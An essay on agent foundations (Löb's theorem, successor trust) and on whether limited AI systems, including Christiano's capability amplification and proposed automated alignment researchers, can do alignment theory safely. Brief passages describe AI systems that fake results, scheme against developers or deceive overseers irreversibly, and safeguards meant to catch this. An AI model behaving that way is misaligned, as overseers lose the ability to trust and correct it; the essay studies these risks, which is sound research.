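# Can limited AI systems do the theory that safe AI needs? Capability amplification and agent foundations

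## What agent foundations is and what progress on it would look like

Some researchers think a very capable AI system will be safe only if someone first works out exactly how such a system should reason and make decisions. Must people finish that theory themselves before anyone builds strong AI, or can weaker AI systems help develop it?

Agent foundations is the search for exact, general theories of how an agent should reason, decide and trust other agents. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which called the core of its programme "highly reliable agent design". Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out that programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human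 system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Building one requires at least specifying those goals and designing a system that reliably pursues the goals it has. Agent foundations is mostly about the design problem, and even a perfect theory of reasoning would not settle which goals a system should have.

Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics partly because they thought it would be unsafe to delegate them to machines. But they say in the same agenda that early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the design work, provided people can trust the research those systems produce. Most of the disagreement is about whether people can trust that research.

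### The four problem areas

In agent foundations, the problem of induction is how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable world and favours the simpler ones. This predictor is outside the world and observes it one bit at a time. A real computer is part of the world, so, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out, its models have to fit inside the thing they model. It is hard to see how a computer could hold a complete model of the room it is in, since the model would have to include the computer and the model itself. Learning about the world can also make a goal hard to apply. Suppose that people ask a system to make diamond and define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system's best theory of physics turns out to describe the world in other terms, the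 system needs a way to identify atoms in those terms.

Decision theory is the study of what makes an action the best one available. The standard puzzle uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays. In the puzzle, you play against an exact copy of yourself. If you reason causally in the ordinary way, you treat the copy's move as fixed, because nothing you do can physically affect it, and so you betray. But the copy will do whatever you do, so if you cooperated, it would too. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that accounts for this logical link. They note that the link quickly becomes less clear, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or match your choice only 98% of the time.

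Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from things one already knows. For example, suppose a ball is dropped into a box through a hole in the top, passes through a very complicated machine, and comes out of one of two holes at the bottom. You could have the full blueprint and still be unable to tell which hole the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory offers no good way to set the odds, because it assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of every hypothesis at once, which no physical reasoner does.

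The last problem is reasoning about more capable successors, which MIRI's researchers named Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent can't predict a smarter system's every move without being just as smart, so it needs other grounds for confidence in that system. The builders of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible games, and so, as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* puts it, they had a well-justified but abstract belief that it was "trying to win". The question is whether anyone can make that sort of belief exact, and whether an AI system could hold it about its own next version.

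### A successor that acts on proofs

This last area has a worked example simple enough to follow from start to finish. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a fuller version.

Suppose a program, the parent, must decide whether to build a successor. The parent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The parent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only when it has a proof in T that some other action is at least as good. The successor will follow the same rule and use the same T. The only difference is that the successor is faster and will find proofs about actions the parent never considered.

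To trust the successor, in this example, means to have a proof in T that building it is at least as good as the default. The obvious argument goes like this:

1. Whatever the successor does, it either takes the default action or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does is at least as good as the default, and building it is fine.

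The parent can establish the claim about the successor's behaviour by reading its code. The problem is the claim that T proves only truths. A person looking at T from outside may find this obvious, but the parent can use it only if T itself proves it.

Write □P for "T proves P". The parent needs T to prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") for every sentence P that the successor might act on. Löb's theorem rules this out:

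*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

In other words, T proves "if T proves P, then P" only when it already proves P. The theorem holds for any formal system that has mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. It grew out of a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces back to Gödel's work. Gödel had built a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T does prove such a sentence. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem keeps appearing in AI papers because it captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

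The proof is short given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

- Suppose that T proves □P → P. Make a new system, T*, by adding "P is false" to T as an axiom.
- T* proves that T does not prove P. (If T did, P would be true, and T* has an axiom to the contrary.)
- If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. T* can follow this reasoning too, so T* proves that T* is consistent.
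- By Gödel's theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent. "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Let P be "0 = 1". If T assumes that everything it proves is true, then it proves that 0 = 1, which makes it useless. The same reasoning works if P is "setting fire to the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing", so the parent can prove that too. If the parent drops the assumption, it avoids these conclusions, but it can't approve a successor that shares its standards, even when the successor is clearly acceptable. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

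The theorem shows only that the parent lacks a general reason, in advance, to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. If the successor handed over a finished proof that a certain action is good, the parent could still check it line by line and reach the same conclusion inside T. So the difficulty arises for an agent that means to rewrite itself or leave its successor unsupervised, but not when one fixed checker inspects every proof before anything happens.

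To argue that the problem isn't an artefact of formal logic, Fallenstein and Soares give an example that uses hardly any. An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same position a moment later, with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. The later self reasons identically, and the button never gets pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox, and it arises because the agent trusts its later self too much. An agent that uses plain ZFC escapes the paradox because it can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button now.

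Replacing proofs with probabilities hasn't solved the problem either. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced one such attempt by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later proposed capability amplification, a way to get strong results from many calls to a weak system. According to Fallenstein and Soares, his system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The problem also remains for real machines, which have limited memory and speed, because Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

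One partial fix is to build a ladder of systems: T0 is ZFC, T1 is ZFC plus the assumption that ZFC's proofs are reliable, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. But each successor must use a weaker system than its parent, and after seven rewrites the agent is at T0, with no lower system left for a successor to use. Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in another partial fix, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true things, where each system can prove that the *next* one is reliable. An agent using this sequence never runs out of successors it can approve, but the reliability proofs cover only statements of a restricted form. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" qualifies if a computer could in principle check it for each t.

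A real solution would have to let the parent approve a successor whose actions it can't predict, and keep working for any number of generations. It must not let the agents postpone acting forever. Presumably it should also work for agents that reason with probabilities, because almost no practical reasoning consists of proofs.

### Proving, defining and applying

People can mean quite different things by "progress" in this field, and whether an AI system could make that progress depends a good deal on which they mean.

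Sometimes progress means proving a theorem that somebody has already stated. Soares and Fallenstein report one such success in decision theory. Bárász and colleagues modelled agents that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other, and found that some of these agents reliably cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can't be exploited. Once the statement is precise, anyone competent can check the proof, and a computer can too if somebody writes it out in full.

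But a correct theorem can tell us very little. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies successor trust in agents that maximise expected utility, which means choosing whatever has the best average outcome by the agent's own standards. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, the agent picks its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. The paper assumes that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on its code. It then proves that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof takes a few lines. For any policy that involves rewriting, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and fairness gives the two equal payoffs.

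They say that this is not very satisfying. An agent that settles everything in a single calculation has no later self to trust, so the hard part of the problem never comes up. They prove a similar result for a second version that chooses its responses one at a time, as a real agent would more nearly have to do. But this proof needs what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", that the agent's separate choices fit together well, so it assumes the trust it was meant to derive. They also try weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as sketches. Others are still working on the problem. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on a discussion forum where much of this research appears, lists a small result on successor trust by James Payor from May 2025 and an announcement of a 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University.

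The main thing Demski and colleagues lack is the right definition, a statement that would resolve the original worry if someone proved it. Finding one is a different job from proving things, and it is hard to say when it is finished. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, describes being stuck on this job. By then researchers had formal fixes that got past both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but they were still dissatisfied and had trouble saying why, so they made up harder tests.

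In one of these tests, an agent proves a difficult result and writes it down in a notebook. When the question comes up again a week later, the agent reads the notebook and knows that it must have proved the result, but because of Löb's theorem it can't conclude that the result is true. Most of the designs being considered failed this test. In another test, an agent watches a copy of itself, in the same situation, take some action. It seems that the agent should be able to save effort by doing the same. One reader objected that somebody could then tell the agent that it was about to take a certain action, and the agent would infer that the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was. The notes now stipulate that the copy must have made its decision independently. By that point the participants were arguing about whether passing the test was good, rather than whether a design passed it.

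Soares and Fallenstein give a historical example of a useful definition. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no chess move follows necessarily from the one before, as each step in a calculation does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can run that search to the end, but the description showed people what practical chess programs were approximating, which helped them judge whether a shortcut made sense. Researchers in agent foundations hope to do the same for intelligence in general. That is a big hope to rest on one analogy, and chess had the advantage that everybody already agreed on the rules and on what counts as winning.

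The remaining job is to show that a theory applies to a system somebody has built. Soares and Fallenstein say that this part must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems are on the way, while work on stating the problem can start at once. Existing theory is still far from applying to real systems. Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent which reasons about the world by formal logic is unrealistic, but defend it as a starting point, partly because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code. That defence looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and not on code that anyone could read and reason about. Demski and colleagues say their own theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice.

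One way to narrow the gap is to change the systems. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a self-modifying program to attach a proof to each modification, and thinks progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth another look. If the checker stays fixed and separate, such a system never has to prove that its own future proofs are sound, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. Someone still has to choose which property the proofs should establish, which is again the problem of definition.

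### Why anyone thinks the theory is needed

The basic case for agent foundations is that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and many plausible systems will eventually become too capable for anyone to correct. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide don't really understand what they are doing, and will make many mistakes. If even minor design mistakes are likely to be catastrophic in a system nobody can correct, its designers need that understanding before they build it.

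Soares and Fallenstein think that testing an AI system is necessary but not enough. They cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002, in which a search program was meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant would never have produced this solution. A system more inventive than its designers would have many more such options, and some of them might appear only outside the laboratory.

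In the step about minor mistakes, Soares claims that many early design mistakes that *look* small produce systems that are extremely hard to align later. He compares them to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. This step is the easiest one to overstate, and Soares has clarified that he doesn't think an advanced AI must be free of bugs, or proven safe, to be worth running. He expects any large piece of software to have plenty of trivial flaws.

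That correction makes the argument more believable and somewhat less alarming. Soares thinks the most likely result of a serious design flaw is a system that doesn't work. Another likely result is a system so obviously misaligned that its developers know not to release it, but can't fix it in a reasonable time.

One could accept every step of this argument and still think that the understanding should come from somewhere other than the four problem areas, such as experiments on trained networks. Soares replies that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to cope with logical uncertainty, whatever its design, and that understanding such basics should help with many kinds of failure at once. That seems plausible for logical uncertainty but is harder to judge for the other areas, since he does not claim that each open problem matches a particular way for AI to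 go wrong. Also, in the failure he considers likely, the team knows it is stuck, is short of time, and has a fairly capable AI system, so someone would very likely suggest asking the system for help.

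## The argument for letting limited AI systems do the theory

The case for asking AI systems to help, the delegation argument, is about limited systems. These can work on many subjects but are not superhuman across the board. The argument has four premises:

1. Limited systems, alone or in large numbers, can produce new theory.
2. They can do so while remaining safe under methods that people already have.
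3. People can tell the good results from the bad ones.
4. The results come early enough to be useful.

Therefore people need not finish the theory by themselves before they build more capable AI. They may still have to do a lot of it, and someone may have to finish it before anyone builds a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

All four premises have to hold for the same systems at the same time, which is difficult. A proof checker is safe and people can trust its output, but it won't invent a theory of decision. More capable systems are more likely to produce new theory, but they are harder to keep safe, and waiting for them uses up time. So the argument works only if there is a period when AI systems are good enough at theory and people can still use them safely.

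In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect at least half of this. He thinks any AI systems that could escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. They would probably need that ability eventually, because they would face the alignment problem themselves. So for at least some time before people lose control, someone will probably have a system that *could* do the research. Nobody knows how long that would be, and Carlsmith treats getting the research out of the system safely as a separate problem.

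### Three claims that sound alike

People who expect AI to "solve alignment" could mean quite different things, and some of them need much more from the premises than others.

One claim is that AI systems will solve agent foundations. To solve the problem of trust in successors, for example, AI systems would have to supply the missing definition and the proofs, and show that the result applies to real systems. People would also have to be able to recognise the right definition.

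How soon the AI systems would have to do all this depends on when people need the theory. A commenter on Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, doubted that the first superintelligent systems would plan with exotic decision theory. The commenter thought these systems might later discover that agents that do so are especially powerful and try to build them, but hoped to leave that problem to "our aligned superintelligent research assistants". This would give people more time to develop the theory, but only if they can make a superintelligent assistant safe without it. Such an assistant is no longer a limited system, so the premise that it is safe is much harder to meet.

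A different claim is that AI systems will find another route to safety, so nobody will need agent foundations. For example, they might develop reliable ways to read a neural network's intentions from its internal workings. People could check many of these new results by experiment, but someone would still have to judge whether the new route is good enough to rely on when the stakes are high. Developers call the argument for such a judgement a safety case. Carlsmith says that even a safety case for a human-level automated researcher is partly a conceptual project, since it has to combine many sorts of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. So people might be able to check every experiment and still be unsure whether the route is good enough.

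The mildest claim is that AI systems will help human theorists work faster. They could prove lemmas, look for counterexamples to a proposed definition, or find relevant old results. People would still choose the definitions and read what the systems produced, so the argument would depend little on the first three premises. But this claim doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. If the theory would take people fifty years, and AI help made them five times as fast, they would still need ten years, and they would have to finish before the AI systems that need the theory were built. The speed-up also has to be large compared with the speed-up that AI systems give the rest of AI research.

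Christiano is fairly hopeful about that comparison. He expects that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly accelerate alignment research. In the same post he wrote that AI systems still weaker than people in many ways would make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but he retracted this after a commenter questioned it. He still thinks the systems may contribute a lot compared with people, while leaving significant room for people to add something. This view is closer to the claim about faster theorists than to the claim that AI systems will do the theory alone.

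### Who has proposed it

Carlsmith isn't sure that anyone ever expected people to do all the work. In what he calls the classic picture, people build a "seed AI", a system short of superintelligence that improves itself many times and stays aligned throughout. A seed AI has to do a kind of alignment research to make each new version of itself safe, which may explain why MIRI's agenda gave so much attention to trust in successors. Carlsmith thinks that many people who resist automated alignment research fear that the work will go to systems that aren't aligned well enough, and don't object to AI systems doing it as such.

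Christiano's scheme starts with a weaker system that people deliberately restrict, for instance by limiting how long it may think about each question. People then combine many copies of it into something stronger (capability amplification), train a new system on what the combination produces (distillation), and repeat. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which another writer compiled and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example of how people might use the resulting assistants. Two countries in an AI arms race each build assistants by this method. The assistants help them negotiate a treaty, which brings a period of stability. People solve foundational safety problems, "e.g. those in MIRI's research agenda", and build a provably safe, self-improving AI only once they have this stability.

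So agent foundations comes after the assistants, and the scheme doesn't require them to be brilliant theorists. The FAQ says the agenda does not aim to deliver centuries' worth of philosophical progress. It suggests that an assistant might match what a team of a thousand competent people could do in ten years, but much faster and more cheaply. The scheme depends mainly on the assistants being safe. It aims to build assistants of any level of capability that only ever try to help their operators, and the FAQ describes keeping that property through repeated amplification as an open question.

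In March 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the idea its most common name, a "minimum viable product" (MVP) for alignment, in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, an MVP is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An MVP for alignment would be a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike pointed out that people can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may not be among them. An AI system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best researchers to help, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. It might produce a million ideas, from which people could pick the best.

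This depends heavily on people being able to pick well. Leike thinks they can. In 2023 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". He thought that people might not need any fundamentally new ideas about alignment themselves. The main drawback he saw was that a slightly different system might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. But he expected AI systems to take over machine learning research whether or not anyone worked on an alignment MVP.

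The proposal became a company programme in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. To build it, the team planned to use AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to judge, and to search models automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

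The team lasted less than one year. Leike announced his departure in May 2024, Sutskever left too, and OpenAI closed the team, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or something else. This history bears on whether the results would come in time, because a company can have capable systems and still not use them enough for safety. It is not much evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, since nobody built one.

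Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument. By an alignment MVP he means AI systems that safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He doesn't assume that people would then step aside, and they might keep checking the work for a long time. He also argues for aiming at an alignment MVP instead of going straight for an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could build an alignment MVP. But people may be able to build only a weaker alignment MVP, and need its help to get further.

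This shows that the route through an alignment MVP can work whenever the purely human route can. The MVP route may be less safe, though, because it requires someone to build AI systems as good as the best researchers while much of the theory is still missing. Carlsmith accepts something like this. He thinks that if the world could hold back AI development for long enough, it would probably make sense to get as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would be human labour.

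OpenAI's current plan is broader than its 2023 plan. In September 2026 OpenAI said it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works on "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. It reported that, by its own measurements, it already had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants the full researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the roadmap with both dates in autumn 2025, and The Decoder described it before the September 2026 announcement.

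Fortune (2026) reports that many AI companies are trying to get AI systems to build better ones. Many safety experts fear this, while some people hope it will lead to a breakthrough in alignment. This trend makes Leike's drawback harder to avoid. The Superalignment team wanted an automated researcher for alignment, but the one OpenAI now plans would also make AI more capable, so it matters a great deal how the company divides the researcher's time.

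### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith proposes that AI systems begin with research that can be checked by experiment or formal proof. One of his examples is a study in which language models trained on insecure code became misaligned in other ways as well. AI systems would then take on what he calls conceptual research, which people have to judge by thinking and arguing because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle its results.

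The experimental work would give people better ways to judge the conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists who don't know string theory well to reproduce those results with the model's help. If some way of working with the model reliably gets them to the right answer, it might also work in fields where nobody has an answer to check against. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments like this. They could also look for signs of scheming, where a system secretly works against its developers to gain power.

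Agent foundations is mostly conceptual research. Carlsmith's examples of such research include attempts to formalise agency and reasoning under logical uncertainty. This work often contains theorems, but for now its main contribution is usually the formalisation, and no formal method can show that a formalisation is adequate.

So if people follow Carlsmith's order, most of the help with agent foundations comes late, when AI systems can already do first-rate experimental research. That would be a serious problem if people needed the theory to make those systems safe. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they don't. He thinks an alignment MVP mainly requires a huge amount of experimental work of the kind researchers already do, though he assumes a safe superintelligence will require a lot more conceptual research.

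The move from experimental to conceptual research is the part I would expect to go wrong, if anything does.

Carlsmith admits experiments like the one with string theory are harder to run in subjects such as philosophy, which have fewer agreed answers to test against. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it in time. He concludes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. If he is right, experiments won't settle some of the most important questions.

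### Whether the plan is circular

People want AI systems to do alignment research because they don't yet know how to align AI systems. But they can't safely rely on the research unless they can trust the systems that produced it, and if they could already build trustworthy systems, they would hardly need the research. Christiano raises a related question himself: "if humans don't solve alignment, then why think AIs will solve it?" He agrees that early help from AI systems doesn't make the problem go away.

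The usual reply is that a limited system is easier to align than a superintelligence, and that people have to solve only the easier problem themselves. A system at the level of a good human researcher is less able to fool the people who check its work. In Leike's view, it also doesn't need open internet access, and it doesn't have to tell people everything it knows, as long as it sometimes tells them something helpful.

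A system might even do useful work while being badly aligned. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano compared such a system to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. The employee will still come up with good ideas if that is the best way to get a good review, but might also fake some numbers. The manager can stop that kind of fraud by reviewing the work over a longer period, but the employee will still care only about the reviews. Christiano worries that such fixes will keep working until the systems find a way to deceive people that nobody can reverse.

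*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on the alignment research blog of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar approach to early general AI systems. It argues that developers should make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them correct course if a model turns out to be misaligned. Developers could then start without a full solution to alignment, though they would have to notice the misalignment in time.

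Carlsmith answers the charge of circularity with an analogy. People don't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI system that can do physics, so perhaps they don't have to do a lot of conceptual alignment research to build a system that can do that research. This shows that the plan isn't logically circular. But alignment research is partly about how to find out whether an AI system is honest, whereas nobody needs new physics to find out whether an automated physicist is honest. The analogy therefore doesn't settle how much alignment research people must do before they can delegate the rest.

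The two sides disagree mainly about that amount. Carlsmith doubts that safely automating top-level alignment research already involves almost all of the core difficulty of aligning a superintelligence, because he expects superintelligence to bring distinctive problems. This is a good reason to think that aligning a superintelligence is harder, but aligning the automated researcher could still be too hard for people to manage in time.

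One trustworthy automated researcher isn't enough, because its work has to make a more capable system safe, which then has to do the same for the next one, and so on. Leike finds this encouraging, since aligning the next generation is much easier than aligning a superintelligence in one go. But if each system is slightly less trustworthy than the one before, the losses could add up over many generations. This is an informal version of the parent program's problem with its successor. Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply, because people would rely mostly on experiments and inspection instead of proofs in a fixed formal system. They would still need some reason to trust a system more capable than the ones that helped build it, and Christiano's amplification scheme is the most detailed attempt to provide one.

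## Capability amplification: whether many small steps can produce new theory

Christiano defined the amplification step of his scheme in *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay he first published in 2016. Nobody can write down exactly what a powerful AI system should do, so he proposed instead to define a way of improving a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.

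Suppose A is a question-answering system. You have a question and a time limit, and you can use A freely, think for yourself and use other tools. The answer you have when time runs out is the answer of the amplified policy, which Christiano writes as A⁺.

In his example, A can't directly answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. But A can tell you that people measure solubility by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. You then ask how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A says 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. From those answers, you work out that sugar is about six times more soluble.

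The process behind A⁺ can be extremely slow. In Christiano's example, one run of A takes a second and the process may take a day, which is enough time for 86,400 runs in a row, or many more if copies run in parallel. A⁺ also only has to be better than A, which is much easier than being good in an absolute sense. Christiano thinks these look like large advantages over building a good system from scratch, but he accepts that the problem may turn out to be the original alignment problem restated.

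### Amplify, distil, repeat

A process that needs a day for each question would make a poor assistant. Christiano's scheme therefore follows each amplification with distillation:

1. A person answers many questions with the help of copies of the current system.
2. Developers train a new system to give the same answers directly.
3. The person starts again, now with copies of the new system.

In the simplest version, the new system learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification.

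At the start the system answers at random, so it gives the person no help. The next system therefore learns only what the person can answer alone. Once the system can answer those questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them up, and the next system learns those too. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares each round to two steps forward and one step back, because the distilled system is better than the one the round began with but worse than the person and the copies together.

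Teamwork between copies of a model doesn't have to be efficient. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, developers still have something better to train on. The loop can therefore continue as long as teamwork helps at all, but whether it stops helping at some level of ability is an open question.

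### How far the loop can go

To make that question exact, Christiano starts with a class of policies that people can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C in the class is *reachable* from A if either

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some policy B in the class is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

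C is reachable from A if there is a chain of policies from A to C in which amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing.

An *obstruction* divides the class of policies into a lower and an upper part, such that the method can't amplify any policy in the lower part into one at least as good as any policy in the upper part. If some policy is unreachable, there must be an obstruction somewhere below it. Christiano wants researchers to look both for better amplification methods and for obstructions that show the limits of those methods.

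A chain may exist that no one can find. A commenter on the essay pointed out that amplifying a worse policy might produce a better result than amplifying a better one, so always taking the best available policy could lead to a dead end.

Christiano describes one obstruction. Suppose your brain contains a random function. Someone reads you a string of ones and zeros at one digit per second, and you reply with a one or a zero. Nobody can work out your reply except by asking you. If the amplification process lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will yield your reply to a string of N + 1 digits, because nobody has time to read it to you. This doesn't matter if the replies are noise, but if they contain information about how to make accurate predictions, an amplified system will lack that information and a rival system might have it.

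The same essay describes what happens if the rounds never stop. Let H be a person who works for one day with whatever tools are available, apart from the system itself. Amplifying the trivial policy gives H working alone. Amplifying again gives H with the power to consult H, and so on. After any number of rounds, the result can be unrolled into copies of H who consult other copies of H. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit, which Christiano calls Ω. Nobody could compute Ω, but it has a short description. If Ω can't do a task, the loop can't reach a policy that can.

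So whether amplification can produce new theory depends on whether an unlimited number of people, each working for a single day, could produce it together.

### Errors in a large tree

Even if such a group could do the work in principle, its members will make mistakes. Suppose that the copy at the top asks three others for help, each of those asks three more, and this continues to depth five. The total number of calls is

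1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

If each call independently has a 1% chance of going wrong and nobody checks the results, the chance that all 364 are right is 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6%. Some mistakes won't affect the final answer, but one false lemma can invalidate a proof.

Voting helps a lot here. If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 364 majority answers are right is then about 90%, using three times as many calls. With five copies per question, that chance is about 99.6%.

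Voting works only if the copies make mistakes on different questions. If they all share a misconception, they will all vote for the same wrong answer. If every copy gets the same 1% of questions wrong, voting changes nothing, and the chance of a fully correct tree stays at 2.6%. Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, three-way voting raises that chance only to about 64%, and adding more voters can't raise it above about 69%. Copies of one person, or of one trained model, have learned the same things from the same sources, so shared errors seem likely.

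The obvious argument for trusting a successor relies on the claim that whatever the formal system T proves is true. Someone who doesn't know Löb's theorem would probably let the parent program use that claim, and a thousand such people would probably vote to allow it too. A copy assigned to derive something absurd from the claim would be more likely to find the problem than another voter would. So giving the copies different tasks may be more useful than giving more copies the same task.

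### Ideas that take longer than a day to learn

Reliability wouldn't be enough if the work needed an idea that no copy had time to understand. Christiano raises this difficulty himself, with the example of writing a very good textbook on general relativity when the copies are people who have never met calculus. Normally, somebody would learn the theory and then write the book, but one day may be too short for that, whatever the person reads. So the understanding has to be spread across many copies, who must still produce individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano says this sounds like a hard problem.

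Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, sets a harder test. His copies start with arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by the end of their day, and together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without writing out the enormous table (the Hessian) that contains them all. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that any picture of Hessian-free optimisation would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, or that such a person would think of the picture if it existed.

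This case is closer to what the delegation argument needs, because the copies have to discover something and not just explain it.

One reply is that the copies can use shared notes. The FAQ distinguishes a weak version of the limit, where copies can only ask and answer questions, from a strong version, where they can also write to a common memory. It suggests that in the strong version, people who don't know calculus could build a rocket, with the knowledge stored in the memory while they work on it like ants in a colony. The FAQ expresses some confusion about how this would work in detail.

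A commenter defending Christiano's proposal on the page of Yudkowsky's critique argued that people can divide up anything they can formalise, because each person can apply a few formal rules without seeing the rest. On this view, intuition only helps people reach quickly what they could also reach slowly with the rules. That seems right for calculus, where working out a derivative consists of small steps. The argument is less helpful for agent foundations, where researchers are trying to find a good formalisation in the first place.

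Other supporters put their hope in very long periods of thought. The FAQ argues that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries. It supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points makes the work take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. The assumed ratio is the weak point, since some ideas may stay out of a person's reach however long they think. The argument also concerns one person who remembers what they have learned. If the two billion years were divided into single days, everything learned would have to be passed on from each day to the next.

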